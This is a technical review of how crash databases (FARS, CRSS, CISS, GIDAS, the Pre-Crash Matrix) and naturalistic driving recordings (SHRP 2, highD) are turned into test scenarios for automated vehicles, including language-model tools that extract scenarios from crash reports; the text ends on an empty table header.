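# Crash Data and Naturalistic Driving Data as Sources of Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles

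## Test scenarios and the two kinds of driving record

An automated vehicle performs some or all of the driving task in place of a human driver. SAE International, a standards body, defines levels of automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must watch the system constantly and step in when it fails. From Level 3 upwards, responsibility passes from the driver to the vehicle, and the maker needs strong evidence of safety before launch. Much of that evidence comes from test scenarios. A scenario is a short description of a traffic situation, its road users and how they move, precise enough for engineers to simulate it or stage it on a test track.

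Fatal crashes are too rare for ordinary driving to replace scenario tests. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, reports in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) that 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet that drove as well as American drivers would cover about 84 million miles for each death, and a sound comparison needs many deaths. In *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that it would take 11 billion miles to show that an automated vehicle has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers by a set margin. They also cite an estimate of 6.6 billion kilometres for a motorway system in Germany.

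Most of those miles would also yield little, since nothing happens for long stretches of a motorway journey. Scenario-based testing skips these and keeps the situations in which a vehicle could make a mistake. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, date the move towards this approach to 2017, and United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has since included scenarios in its requirements. Regulators test emergency braking with a short, fixed list of scenarios, but Riedmaier and colleagues warn that makers of automated vehicles would tune their systems to such a list. Test engineers therefore need a large and varied supply, which they take mostly from records of real traffic.

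### From a situation in words to one with numbers

A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. Scenarios have no agreed length, though Riedmaier and colleagues put the typical duration at around ten seconds. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a scenario with pass and fail criteria a *test case*.

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out three levels of detail that much of the later literature has adopted. A rear-end conflict, with invented but plausible numbers, shows how they relate:

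- **Functional scenario**, in words: on a straight, dry motorway one car follows another in the same lane, and the car in front brakes hard.
- **Logical scenario**, with ranges: both cars travel at 20 to 35 m/s, the gap between them is 10 to 60 m, and the lead car slows at 2 to 8 m/s².
- **Concrete scenario**, with one value each: both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the gap is 25 m, and the lead car slows at 5 m/s².

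Only the concrete version can run in a simulator. The ranges are continuous, so the logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, and the tester has to choose among them. A logical scenario may also include a probability distribution over its ranges, which makes the choice less arbitrary but has to come from data. The example covers only the moving objects. A full description would add the road, the traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to either, and the environment, including the weather.

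*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that are concrete at the level of attributes from those that are concrete at the level of trajectories. The three values above are attributes. They determine the cars' trajectories only if we assume that the lead car brakes at a constant rate and know what the following driver does.

Engineers also work in the opposite direction, from a record to more general scenarios. A few seconds of a recorded drive already form a concrete scenario. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how to assign such a scenario to the logical scenario whose parameter ranges contain its values, or how to create a new logical scenario if none fits.

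Two measures recur throughout this field. *Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. Two seconds after the lead car in the example begins to brake, it has slowed to 15 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 15 m. If the follower has not reacted,

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed = 15 m ÷ (25 − 15) m/s = 1.5 s.

The real collision would come sooner, after about 1.2 seconds, because the lead car is still slowing and TTC ignores that.

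*Delta-v* is the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact, and researchers use it as a measure of crash severity. If the follower never brakes, it strikes the lead car with a closing speed of 15.8 m/s. For two cars of equal mass that move on together after the impact, each car's share is half:

Delta-v = closing speed × other car's mass ÷ total mass = 15.8 m/s × ½ = 7.9 m/s, or about 28 km/h.

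### Two purposes for a scenario set

In the Gothenburg doctoral thesis *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, Wu (2026) distinguishes two uses of simulated scenarios. *Safety assurance* checks whether a system performs safely across its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions its maker intends it for. *Safety impact assessment* estimates how many crashes or injuries the system would prevent across a whole population of traffic.

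These uses place different requirements on the scenarios. An engineer working on assurance wants difficult and unusual cases, and a scenario that exposes a fault is useful however rarely it occurs. Passing every scenario in a finite set proves nothing about the scenarios outside it. An analyst estimating safety impact needs the proportions to be right. Suppose a system prevents 90 per cent of mild rear-end crashes and 30 per cent of severe ones, and that mild ones outnumber severe ones on the road by twenty to one. A set with equal numbers of each would give an effectiveness of 60 per cent, when the true figure is 87 per cent. Such a set lacks *representativeness*, which is how closely a set of scenarios matches the real population of events it stands for.

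In practice the two uses overlap. Wu notes that an impact estimate is often one part of a wider safety argument. Riedmaier and colleagues list how to draw a conclusion about overall safety from verdicts on single scenarios among the method's main unsolved problems.

### Baseline, treatment and three ways to form a baseline

To estimate a system's impact, the analyst simulates a set of scenarios without the system, which gives the *baseline*, and then the same scenarios with it, which gives the *treatment*. In the example above, the baseline is a follower who never brakes and a collision with a Delta-v of 28 km/h. In the treatment, an emergency braking system responds one second after the lead car starts to slow and brakes at 6 m/s², so the follower stops about 10 m short. Repeating this comparison over thousands of scenarios gives the number of crashes avoided and the change in severity of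 the rest. The method is called *counterfactual simulation* when the baseline is a recorded event and the analyst replays it with one thing changed.

The result depends heavily on which situations go into the baseline. P.E.A.R.S., a group of 31 companies, research institutes and universities that works on common methods for such studies, has therefore classified the ways of building a baseline. *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment*, by Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues, distinguishes three types.

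*Type A* uses original cases, unaltered. A French study of emergency braking for pedestrians, for example, used crashes from a national database for 2011 in which the front of a car struck a pedestrian and the speed or path was known. The cases were weighted to represent 197 deaths, 1,863 severe injuries and 3,103 slight ones. Wimmer and colleagues advise analysts to rerun even the unaltered baseline in their own simulator, because otherwise a difference between the recorded outcome and the simulated treatment may come from the simulator instead of the safety system. Type A needs no elaborate model of driver behaviour, since the simulated cars follow the original paths. However, analysts cannot enlarge the database, and each case is short, often five seconds or less.

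*Type B* starts from real cases and modifies them. An analyst may supply a speed missing from the file, fit an older car with the stability control that newer cars have, or repeat a crash on wet and icy roads. One crash can become many simulations, but Wimmer and colleagues point out that the variants do not make the sample more representative, because the number of original crashes stays the same. Each variant also has to be plausible. If the analyst changes a driver's reaction, someone must judge how likely the new reaction is.

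*Type C* builds synthetic cases from statistics, such as distributions of speed, following distance and braking, rather than from individual cases. A *synthetic crash* is a simulated crash that comes from a model or an altered recording and does not copy a real one. Some studies need only a handful of typical cases (type C1). For example, a European project on emergency braking for cyclists used crash data from six countries, with extra observations at Dutch junctions, to propose a test matrix for the consumer-testing body Euro NCAP. Other studies use very large samples (type C2). One simulation of pedestrians crossing a street needed 18 million crossings in the baseline and 100 million with the protection system, because most crossings end safely and the analyst needed enough crashes to detect a difference.

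Synthetic cases can last as long as the analyst wishes and can include surrounding traffic. This matters because an automated vehicle may avoid a conflict by acting long before the last five seconds. But synthetic cases have no direct link to a real event, so their usefulness depends on how well the driver model reproduces the ways crashes happen.

False alarms, in which a system brakes when it should not, are hazardous and annoying. Only situations that did not end in a crash can reveal them. For types A and B, the analyst must find such situations in the source data, and a crash database contains none.

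### The records themselves

Scenario builders draw on crash data and naturalistic driving data. *Crash data* are collected after a crash and consist of police reports, in-depth investigations and the files of event data recorders. An *event data recorder* (EDR) is a device in a car that stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar signals around a crash. An in-depth investigation usually includes a *reconstruction*, in which an expert uses marks, damage, final positions and statements to calculate how the vehicles moved before and during the impact. *Naturalistic driving data* are unobtrusive recordings of everyday driving, made in participants' own cars or at a fixed site.

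NHTSA runs three of the crash databases. The *Fatality Analysis Reporting System* (FARS) is a census of fatal crashes, which state employees code from existing documents. The *Crash Report Sampling System* (CRSS) samples police reports of crashes of every severity and contains only what the officers wrote. For the *Crash Investigation Sampling System* (CISS), trained technicians go to the site, inspect the vehicles and interview the people involved. For years CISS covered only crashes in which a passenger vehicle had to be towed. In 2024 NHTSA added crashes that injured or killed pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside motor vehicles, according to its *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025).

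The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) is a joint project of the federal road research institute BASt and the car industry's research association. BASt's *Accident research* describes how its teams document injury crashes on the scene around Hannover and Dresden. *Organizational form*, from MHH, the medical school that hosts the Hannover team, reports that 500 to 3,000 items of information are recorded for each crash. The Dresden company VUFO turns part of this material into the Pre-Crash Matrix (PCM), which holds the reconstructed motion before impact. PCM is also the name of the file format, which anyone has been free to use for other databases since 2019, according to VUFO's *GIDAS Pre-Crash Matrix (PCM)*. *The GIDAS pre-crash-matrix 2016* gives the size and scope of the PCM.

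The largest naturalistic driving study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 American drivers. In *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) count about 7,000 *near-crashes* in the SHRP 2 data, which are events where only a sudden evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed German motorways from a drone. Drivers do not notice a drone, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out, whereas a test car carrying many sensors may change how others drive around it.

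| Dataset | Country and years | Size | What makes an event eligible | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | US, since 1975 | Every eligible crash; 36,297 in 2024 | A death within 30 days of a crash on a public road | Over 170 coded items from police, medical and licensing records; no motion over time | NHTSA, NHTSA |
| CRSS | US, since 2016 | About 51,000 crashes a year, from some 6 million | A police report of damage, injury or death | About 120 coded items from the report; no motion over time | NHTSA, Ali and colleagues |
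| CISS | US, since 2017 | 5,290 crashes in 2024 | A towed passenger vehicle; since 2024, also an injured or killed person outside a motor vehicle | Scene evidence, vehicle damage, interviews, medical records; EDR files for some cars | NHTSA, Wu |
| GIDAS | Germany, since 1999 | About 2,000 crashes a year | Personal injury, in the Hannover or Dresden area | 500 to 3,000 items per crash, from work on the scene | BASt, MHH |
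| PCM | Germany, since 2011 | Over 8,000 crashes by 2016, growing by over 1,000 a year | A reconstructed GIDAS crash | Motion of up to two road users for up to five seconds before impact, with surroundings | *The GIDAS pre-crash-matrix 2016* |
| SHRP 2 | US (six sites), 2010–2013 | 34.5 million miles; about 2,000 crashes | Any trip in a participant's car | Video, radar, position and vehicle signals for whole trips; coded descriptions of selected events | Ali and colleagues |
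| highD | Germany (six sites near Cologne), 2017–2018 | 16.5 hours; 110,000 vehicles; 45,000 km | Any vehicle on the filmed stretch of about 400 m | The path of every vehicle, but nothing from inside the cars | Krajewski and colleagues, *The ConScenD Dataset* |

Investigators open a crash file after a crash and work backwards. They know that the situation was dangerous and how badly it ended, but they have to infer much of what came before, and they have no files on the many drivers who got through the same situation without crashing. Crash files therefore lack *exposure*, meaning the amount of driving or the number of times a situation occurred, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

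Naturalistic driving data include measured motion, encounters that ended safely and the distance driven, but very few serious crashes. At the 2024 US death rate, all the miles driven in SHRP 2 would be expected to include about 0.4 deaths. Anyone building a scenario set has to decide which gaps in either kind of record matter for their purpose, and whether the other kind can fill them.

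## Turning crash reports and reconstructions into scenarios

Engineers who build scenarios from crashes can start from police reports or from expert reconstructions. Police reports cover far more crashes, but they contain little about how the vehicles moved, so the engineers have to supply the speeds and distances. Reconstructions include the motion, but experts produce them for only a small share of crashes. For example, in one common type of crash, a driver turning left at a junction collides with an oncoming car. A difference of a second or two decides whether the crash happens, and the police report does not include that timing.

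### How a police report becomes a crash type

In the US, coders translate a sample of police reports into numbered categories for NHTSA's CRSS database. *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2022) lists the fields that matter most for a scenario. For each vehicle, the coder picks one of 20 movements before the event, such as going straight or turning left. The coder then picks the critical event, which is whatever made the situation dangerous, from 57 options, and any attempt to avoid the crash from 14. Another field lists, in order, the collisions and other events that followed. The coder also matches the crash to a diagram of crash types, which shows how the two vehicles' paths met.

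For a left turn across oncoming traffic, a typical set of codes looks like this:

| Field | Turning car | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Movement before the event | Turning left | Going straight |
| Critical event | This vehicle turning left | Other vehicle entering from the opposite direction |
| Attempt to avoid the crash | Unknown or not reported | Unknown or not reported |
| First collision | Strikes the oncoming car | – |

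Song and colleagues applied these codes to 39,850 two-vehicle crashes at junctions, representing nearly 6 million crashes nationwide from 2016 to 2018. They wrote each crash as a sequence of events and compared sequences by counting the events they had to insert, delete or replace to turn one into another. Grouping similar sequences gave 55 types. Two of these consist mainly of left turns across oncoming traffic. Together they account for 17 per cent of the crashes, and they differ in which car struck the other. In the most common sequence of each type, which covers about half the cases, the files do not show whether either driver braked or swerved.

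NHTSA's own grouping is older and covers more than junctions. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts the police-reported crashes of 2004 that involved at least one car, van or other light vehicle, about 5.9 million in total, into 37 scenarios. It sorts them mainly by the crash type, the movement before the critical event and the critical event itself. Scenario 27 is a left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction with signals, and scenario 29 is the same manoeuvre at a junction without them.

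The typology helps an engineer decide which scenarios to build first, but the order depends on whether they are ranked by number of crashes or by years of healthy life lost. The most common scenario, in which a car runs into a stopped vehicle ahead, accounted for 975,000 crashes and 240,000 lost years. Loss of control without a preceding manoeuvre accounted for fewer crashes (529,000) but more lost years (478,000). Collisions with oncoming traffic in which neither driver was making a manoeuvre are not among the five most frequent scenarios, but they rank fourth for years lost.

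The categories are also too coarse to simulate directly. An earlier General Motors list of 44 crash types included causes, and two of its left-turn types show how much can vary within one manoeuvre. In one, the driver sees the oncoming car but misjudges its distance. In the other, a vehicle waiting to turn left from the opposite side blocks the driver's view, and a car in the lane beyond it hits the turning car. To test an automated vehicle on the second crash, an engineer has to add a third vehicle and position it correctly. Scenarios 27 and 29, both left turns across oncoming traffic, differ only in whether the junction has signals. Najm and colleagues acknowledge that the police codes cannot express some of the detail in the General Motors list.

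One way to add detail is to model which conditions tend to go with each type of crash. Song and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. An engineer can pick a crash type and read off the likely junction layout, traffic control, time of day and driver behaviour. But the output needs checking against the original counts. At four-armed junctions with signals, the most frequent type, about a quarter of the crashes the network generates, is one in which a car crosses into the lane on its left and hits a stopped vehicle facing the other way. In the source data this type accounts for only 0.2 per cent of all crashes, and nearly half of all crashes happened at signals, so its real share at signals must be below one per cent. Song and colleagues propose sampling test scenarios from the network's distribution, which would produce far too many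 of these collisions.

### Speeds and distances that the police did not record

The correct crash type and junction give the engineer only a functional scenario, and very different movements fit the same codes. In an invented example with figures plausible for a town, the turning car has 10 m to cover before it enters the path of the oncoming car, which travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s).

- If the turning car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs √(2 × 10 ÷ 2) = 3.2 s. To collide with it, the oncoming car must be 44 m away when the turn begins.
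- If the turning car rolls through at a steady 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), it needs 1.8 s, and the oncoming car must be 25 m away.

If an automated vehicle replaces the oncoming car, starts to brake one second after the turn begins and slows at 8 m/s², it needs 26 m to stop, 13.9 m before braking and 12.1 m while braking. In the first version it stops with 18 m to spare. In the second it reaches the turning car's path while still moving. The engineer's guess about how the turning driver behaved therefore largely determines whether the vehicle passes the test.

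Fraunhofer IVI, a German transport research institute, generates 900 variations of each crash it processes. *Traffic and accident scenarios merged in the harmonized PCM v5 standard* (Spitzhüttl and Urban, 2019) describes the procedure. The German police database contains about 110 items per crash, including the location, the time, the type and severity of the crash, the road users, a written description and a sketch. Researchers use aerial images and maps to add the lanes, the markings and obstacles to vision, such as trees. They draw a path for each road user on the resulting plan and attach a speed profile from a separate source of data on driving behaviour. The institute processes 5,000 of the roughly 500,000 crashes that police record each year.

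The variations show how much the police record leaves uncertain, and an engineer can test a vehicle against all of them. But like other type B cases, they add no real crashes to the sample, and the record doesn't show which variation is closest to what happened.

The finished cases go into the PCM format, like the GIDAS reconstructions, so a simulator can read both kinds. Spitzhüttl and Urban present the merged database as an advantage. However, two files with identical columns can contain a speed that an expert calculated from skid marks in one case and a typical speed for that kind of road in the other. Anyone who pools the cases needs to keep a label that shows which kind each one is.

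### Reconstructing one left-turn crash

The GIDAS teams collect evidence at the crash scene. VUFO's *Real Traffic Accident Scenarios for Verification and Validation* follows one crash, a left turn across oncoming traffic, through the whole process. The investigators document the junction, its surroundings and the damage to the cars, and they interview the people involved. They measure the site by hand or with a laser scanner and draw a plan showing road markings, buildings, trees and the paths of the vehicles. The plan also shows temporary features, such as construction-site markings, that an ordinary map would lack.

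An expert then reconstructs the crash in PC-Crash, a program that simulates vehicle motion and collisions. The evidence consists of brake and skid marks, the cars' final positions, debris, the interviews and data from any event data recorders. In outline, the expert tries different impact speeds and angles until the simulated cars come to rest where the real ones did, then works back from the impact to the approach.

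A simplified calculation shows how the marks lead to a speed. Suppose the oncoming car left 12 m of skid marks before the impact, and the simulation gives an impact speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h). If the car slowed at 7 m/s² while skidding, then

speed before braking = √(impact speed² + 2 × deceleration × length of marks) = √(10² + 2 × 7 × 12) = 16.4 m/s, or 59 km/h.

Braking from 16.4 to 10 m/s at that rate takes 0.9 seconds. A PCM file covers about five seconds before impact, so the marks in this example account for less than a fifth of the recorded motion. For the rest, the expert has to rely on statements, typical driving or the assumption that the car kept a steady speed, and errors in any of these carry over into the scenario. The turning car may have left no marks, in which case whether it stopped before turning, which was so important in the earlier example, may depend on what its driver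 remembers.

VUFO's own software converts the result into a PCM file, and the collection now holds about 12,000 crashes. For the left-turn case, a further step produces an OpenDRIVE file, which describes the road, and an OpenSCENARIO file, which describes what the road users do on it. Both formats are open, and many simulators can read them. VUFO then adds standard tags for features such as the weather, the type of site and the extremes of speed and acceleration. Engineers can use these tags to select crashes within a vehicle's operational design domain. Since each case is still linked to its GIDAS file, an analyst can also look up how badly people were hurt and estimate the injuries that a safety system would have prevented. Police-based scenarios with assumed speeds give a much weaker basis for such an estimate.

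### From single crashes to a catalogue

A test engineer usually wants a manageable set of typical situations with realistic parameter ranges, which means reducing thousands of concrete scenarios to a few logical ones. *Transfer of Reconstructed Real-World Accident Data into Scenario Catalogues*, by Petzold, Unger and Liers, explains how VUFO built such a catalogue for a project to test driver assistance and automated driving functions during routine vehicle inspections.

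They first weighted the GIDAS crashes to match all German crashes in 2019. Weighting corrects for types of crash that are over- or underrepresented in the sample. If severe crashes made up 30 per cent of a sample but 15 per cent of the national total, each severe case would count as half a crash. They then kept only urban crashes that involved a car and at least one other road user.

GIDAS assigns every crash a three-digit type, and the ten most common types covered 45.9 per cent of the remaining cases. Some types specify the road users, such as type 342, which always involves a car and a crossing cyclist. Others, such as type 321, cover any two road users on crossing paths. Testers need different targets for cyclists and cars, so Petzold and colleagues divided the cases again by road user and added related crash types to each group.

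They took the motion data from the Pre-Crash Matrix, which then contained about 10,300 crashes, including 1,951 suitable collisions between a car and another vehicle. They assigned each vehicle a manoeuvre code at every time step, based on how it moved along and across the road. The codes separate, for instance, cars that crossed a junction at constant speed from cars that had just set off and cars that were slowing down. The catalogue has four main families of scenario: following in one lane, crossing, turning and changing lanes. For each group it gives distributions of speed, acceleration and path, along with road width, lighting, traffic control and obstacles to vision. In one crossing scenario with 202 crashes, 69.3 per cent happened at crossroads, 25.7 per cent at T-junctions and 4.5 per cent at the exits of private properties.

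Petzold and colleagues then wrote three scenarios as files that a simulator can run, one of them a left turn across oncoming traffic. They used median values from the data and made the vehicle under test the one that turns. The same crash can yield a second test with the automated vehicle as the oncoming car, and Song and colleagues recommend testing both roles.

One proposal is that regulators could adopt the median scenario, while consumer groups could take the outermost values of each distribution to create difficult cases. Both suggestions are weak because they treat the parameters one at a time. Two cars collide only if they reach the same place at the same moment. The median speed, distance and acceleration come from different crashes, and together they may describe a situation in which the cars miss each other. Combining the extremes of several distributions can likewise produce a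 case that no driver would ever meet. Splitting the crashes by manoeuvre first reduces the problem, because the crashes within a group are more alike. A safer method is to pick a real crash near the middle of the group, or to sample all the parameters jointly.

Converting the cases into simulator files is also hard to automate fully. Petzold and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the cases and the many ways to write the same event in the open formats, so an expert still has to make choices. They report that VUFO had transferred a few hundred of the simpler cases automatically. On a test track, the moving platform that carries the dummy vehicle could not reproduce all the speeds and accelerations in the crash data.

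### Extracting scenarios from written reports

The narrative in a crash report often contains details that the coded fields leave out, such as the order of events or a parked lorry that hid the other car. Reading thousands of narratives by hand is slow, so several groups have written software that turns them into scenarios. An early tool, AC3R, combined conventional language processing with a structured vocabulary of crash terms and built the cars' paths from fixed rules. *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to read the narratives. Its prompts define each detail to extract and include rules for tricky cases. For example, if a driver meant to turn right but crashed before starting the turn, the model should not list the turn as an action.

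Guo and colleagues compared the tools on 150 reports from an NHTSA study of crash causes. Two of the researchers read every report to establish the correct answers, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The middle column shows GPT-4 without the special prompts.

| Detail in the report | AC3R | GPT-4, plain prompt | SoVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of road users | 94.7 | 100 | 100 |
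| Speed limit | 82.7 | 91.3 | 100 |
| Type of road at the site | 78.7 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Number of lanes | 70.7 | 76.0 | 93.3 |
| Lighting | 76.0 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| Weather | 54.7 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| Direction of travel | 39.3 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Type of collision | 11.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Starting lane | 25.3 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| Actions before the crash | 43.7 | 55.0 | 76.3 |

SoVAR's language model is most accurate on plain facts and least accurate on the starting lane, the weather and the drivers' actions. The starting lane and the actions determine the vehicles' motion. If errors in these two were independent, SoVAR would get both right in about 59 per cent of cases.

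The next step turns these details into movement. In one example, a northbound car turns left on a green light and meets an oncoming southbound car. SoVAR finds the area where the two paths overlap. A constraint solver then looks for positions and speeds that keep each car in a permitted lane, put the turning car on the correct road, and bring both cars to the overlap at the same moment. In this example, each car must also hold a constant speed at or below the speed limit, so the scenario cannot include an oncoming driver who was speeding or who braked at the last second.

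Where a report lacks a detail, SoVAR inserts a default value. Guo and colleagues justify this by assuming that missing details were not crucial to the crash. This assumption is often wrong, because police also leave out details that nobody saw. In CRSS data, for example, what drivers did to avoid a left-turn crash is very often coded as unknown.

SoVAR can place the crash on any road in the simulator's map that has the right type of junction and enough lanes. It fits the vehicle's path to the new road, which avoids an error that arises when a tool simply copies the path. A copied left turn that ends in the correct lane on a narrow road will end on the wrong side of a road twice as wide, so a simple turning crash becomes a case of driving against traffic. But fitting the path also removes whatever was particular about the original junction.

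#### Txt2Sce and its default values

For *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected 387 of the crash reports that companies testing automated vehicles must file with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The set therefore reflects crashes involving automated vehicles rather than those of drivers in general. They removed rear-end crashes by keyword search and passed the remaining 180 reports to the language model DeepSeek. Merging similar cases and dropping the simplest ones left 33 base scenarios. Txt2Sce then varied the speeds, weather, vehicles and obstacles in those scenarios to produce 4,373 scenario files.

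The model identified the number and type of other road users correctly in about 97 per cent of cases, their positions in 87.8 per cent and the sequence of their actions in 90.2 per cent. Ji and colleagues corrected the errors by hand before generating the files. All 33 base scenarios ran in the simulator CARLA, and 31 (93.9 per cent) matched the meaning of the original report. In the other two, the timing of the other vehicles was wrong. Because these figures describe a small group of selected and corrected cases, they do not show how often the method would succeed on unselected reports.

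Txt2Sce fills many of the gaps in crash reports. The model describes each road user's place relative to the automated vehicle, using seven standard positions, and the software picks a road at random from those on the map that fit. It puts vehicles in the leftmost available lane unless their actions require another one. If a report does not mention a car's speed, the default is 6 m/s, about 22 km/h, and a later variation can change this to between 11 and 32 km/h. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the oncoming car might therefore never reach an ordinary urban speed of 50 km/h. A vehicle that handles all these versions safely may still fail at the speeds at which such crashes injure people.

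#### TRACE and the real road layout

A tool can also use the actual road where the crash happened instead of choosing a similar one. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) does this with NHTSA crash records that include the site's coordinates. It downloads the surrounding road network from OpenStreetMap, a free map database, and converts it for CARLA. It also merges separate lane segments into wider road surfaces, because CARLA otherwise prevents cars from crossing solid lines or driving against traffic, and many serious crashes involve these movements.

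The records contain speeds, points of impact and basic manoeuvres but not the cars' starting positions, so TRACE uses a Google Gemini model to infer them. It gives the model the possible stretches of road and instructs it to trace each car's path backwards from the collision, using the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events. The software checks that each car starts on a road and faces the right way, and prompts the model again if it does not.

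Salsabil and Elbaum started with 100 randomly chosen crash reports. TRACE excluded 35 while preparing the maps: 17 because the site had overpasses, tunnels or other vertical features that the software does not support, 10 because information was missing, and 8 because the recorded location was inconsistent. Of the remaining 65, 13 did not result in a collision when simulated, which left 52 reproduced crashes.

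The exclusions and the source both affect which crashes the set contains. Of the 52 crashes, 23 are head-on collisions and only 3 are front-to-rear, although running into a stopped vehicle is the most frequent scenario in NHTSA's typology. The map conversion also flattens every road. In one of the General Motors crash types, a driver pulls out from a stop sign because a hill hides the approaching car. On a flat map, that driver would see the other car in time to avoid the crash.

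TRACE counts a crash as reproduced if it happens within 5 m of the reported location and each car turns left, turns right or goes straight as reported. The point of impact on each car may differ from the report by up to two hours on a clock face, where 12 is the front. In a left-turn crash, the oncoming car often hits the middle of the turning car's right side, at 3 o'clock. The rule would accept anything from 1 to 5 o'clock, which is nearly the whole length of the car. At 20 km/h a car takes about 0.8 seconds to travel its own length, so the timing can be off by several tenths of a second.

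A direct ranking of these tools would mean little because SoVAR was tested on how accurately it reads reports, Txt2Sce on whether its scenarios agree with the text, and TRACE on whether a similar collision occurs. Zhou and colleagues found that the earlier surveys they reviewed all pointed to a lack of standard measures of scenario quality. None of the three tests compares the simulated approach with speeds recorded in the real crash. That matters little when looking for faults in an automated vehicle, but properly weighted reconstructed cases are a better starting point for estimating safety impact.

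## Turning naturalistic recordings into scenarios

Recordings of ordinary driving already contain the motion, measured many times a second, that an engineer starting from a crash report has to supply. But they don't single out the event that matters, so engineers have to find the few seconds worth keeping. SHRP 2 alone produced more than 1 million hours of video, according to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*. A reviewer watching four hours a day would need about a thousand working years to see it all, so software searches first and people check what it finds.

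### From a trip to a coded event

*Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) describes how the study found its events. Four cameras in each car filmed the driver's face, the driver's hands, the road ahead and the road behind. The system also recorded data from a forward radar and accelerometers, along with speed, braking and accelerator position from the car's own network. Before looking for events, staff checked who was driving in almost 6.5 million trip files and kept 5.5 million, because the study could use only people who had given consent.

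About a dozen *triggers* were then applied to these files. A trigger is a rule that flags a moment when a signal crosses a threshold. The main ones are below, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s².

| Trigger | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Hard braking on any road | Deceleration of at least 0.65 g (6.4 m/s²) |
| Braking on a freeway | Deceleration of at least 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) |
| Strong sideways force | At least 0.75 g (7.4 m/s²) for 0.2 s |
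| Sudden braking | Deceleration rising by more than 1 g per second, for 1 s |
| Swerve | Car turns at 8° per second one way, then 8° per second the other way, within 0.75 s |
| Safety system | Anti-lock brakes, stability control or airbag activates, in cars that report it |

Hankey's team chose thresholds that would miss few important events, even though they would also raise many false alarms. Reviewers then watched the video of every flagged moment. They also learned of some events in other ways, such as from a participant's report, fresh damage on a car, or a button that drivers could press.

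The dataset includes events that meet the reviewers' definitions. A crash is any contact that measurably transfers energy, or an unplanned departure from the road, so a tyre that clips a kerb in a tight turn counts. A near-crash requires a rapid, unpremeditated evasive action. Events with less urgent actions are classed separately as conflicts, so reviewers must judge urgency to tell the two apart. The 2016 report lists 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. In the later count by Ali and colleagues, the number of near-crashes has grown much more than the number of crashes, as one might expect because the boundary of the near-crash category is less definite.

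Reviewers next coded 75 variables for each crash and near-crash. They anchored the coding on the precipitating event, the action that started the conflict, such as a lead car braking. For many variables, including distraction, they coded the period from five seconds before that action until the conflict ended. The code list was based on NHTSA's list for police reports, which makes it easier to match a SHRP 2 event to a police-reported crash type. Unlike police-report data, the SHRP 2 values came from video, and a second person checked every coded event. However, the cameras and sensors were all in one car, so the files usually contain very little about what the other driver was doing or looking at.

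The study also needed samples of ordinary driving. Hankey and colleagues give the example of checking a mirror, which drivers do so often that it precedes many crashes. Someone who looked only at crashes might conclude that checking mirrors causes them. The team drew 20,000 random moments of driving above 5 mph, in proportion to how long each participant drove, and coded 37 of the variables for each moment. They had also considered instead matching each crash with moments at the same time of day or in the same weather. That design can give sharper comparisons, but it cannot show how common a behaviour is in normal driving.

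The choice of threshold affects which events become scenarios. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² to avoid the car in front meets the freeway trigger but not the general one, so the same manoeuvre on a city street may never reach a reviewer. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) notes that changing the cut-off changes both the number of harsh-braking events and the ranking of drivers. The required duration also affects how many events qualify. In NGSIM, a US dataset of vehicle paths filmed from above motorways, *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) counts 17 cases of hard braking that lasted two seconds, 8 that lasted three and 3 that lasted four.

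Triggers also depend on a driver reacting. If two cars miss each other by half a metre because neither driver noticed the other, nobody brakes or swerves, so no trigger fires. Such an event is a good test for an automated vehicle, but finding it requires the positions of both cars.

### Recordings from the roadside and the air

Cameras and laser scanners outside the traffic record every road user in view. Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, describe a German project that set out to record *near misses*, which they define as situations where chance, more than anyone's controlled behaviour, prevented the crash. This is broader than the SHRP 2 near-crash, since it does not require an evasive manoeuvre. The project filtered crash databases and police records to find sites with many crashes of a relevant type,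 and recorded there. It used several platforms:

| Platform | Sensor | Longest recording | Missing from the data | Conditions that limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
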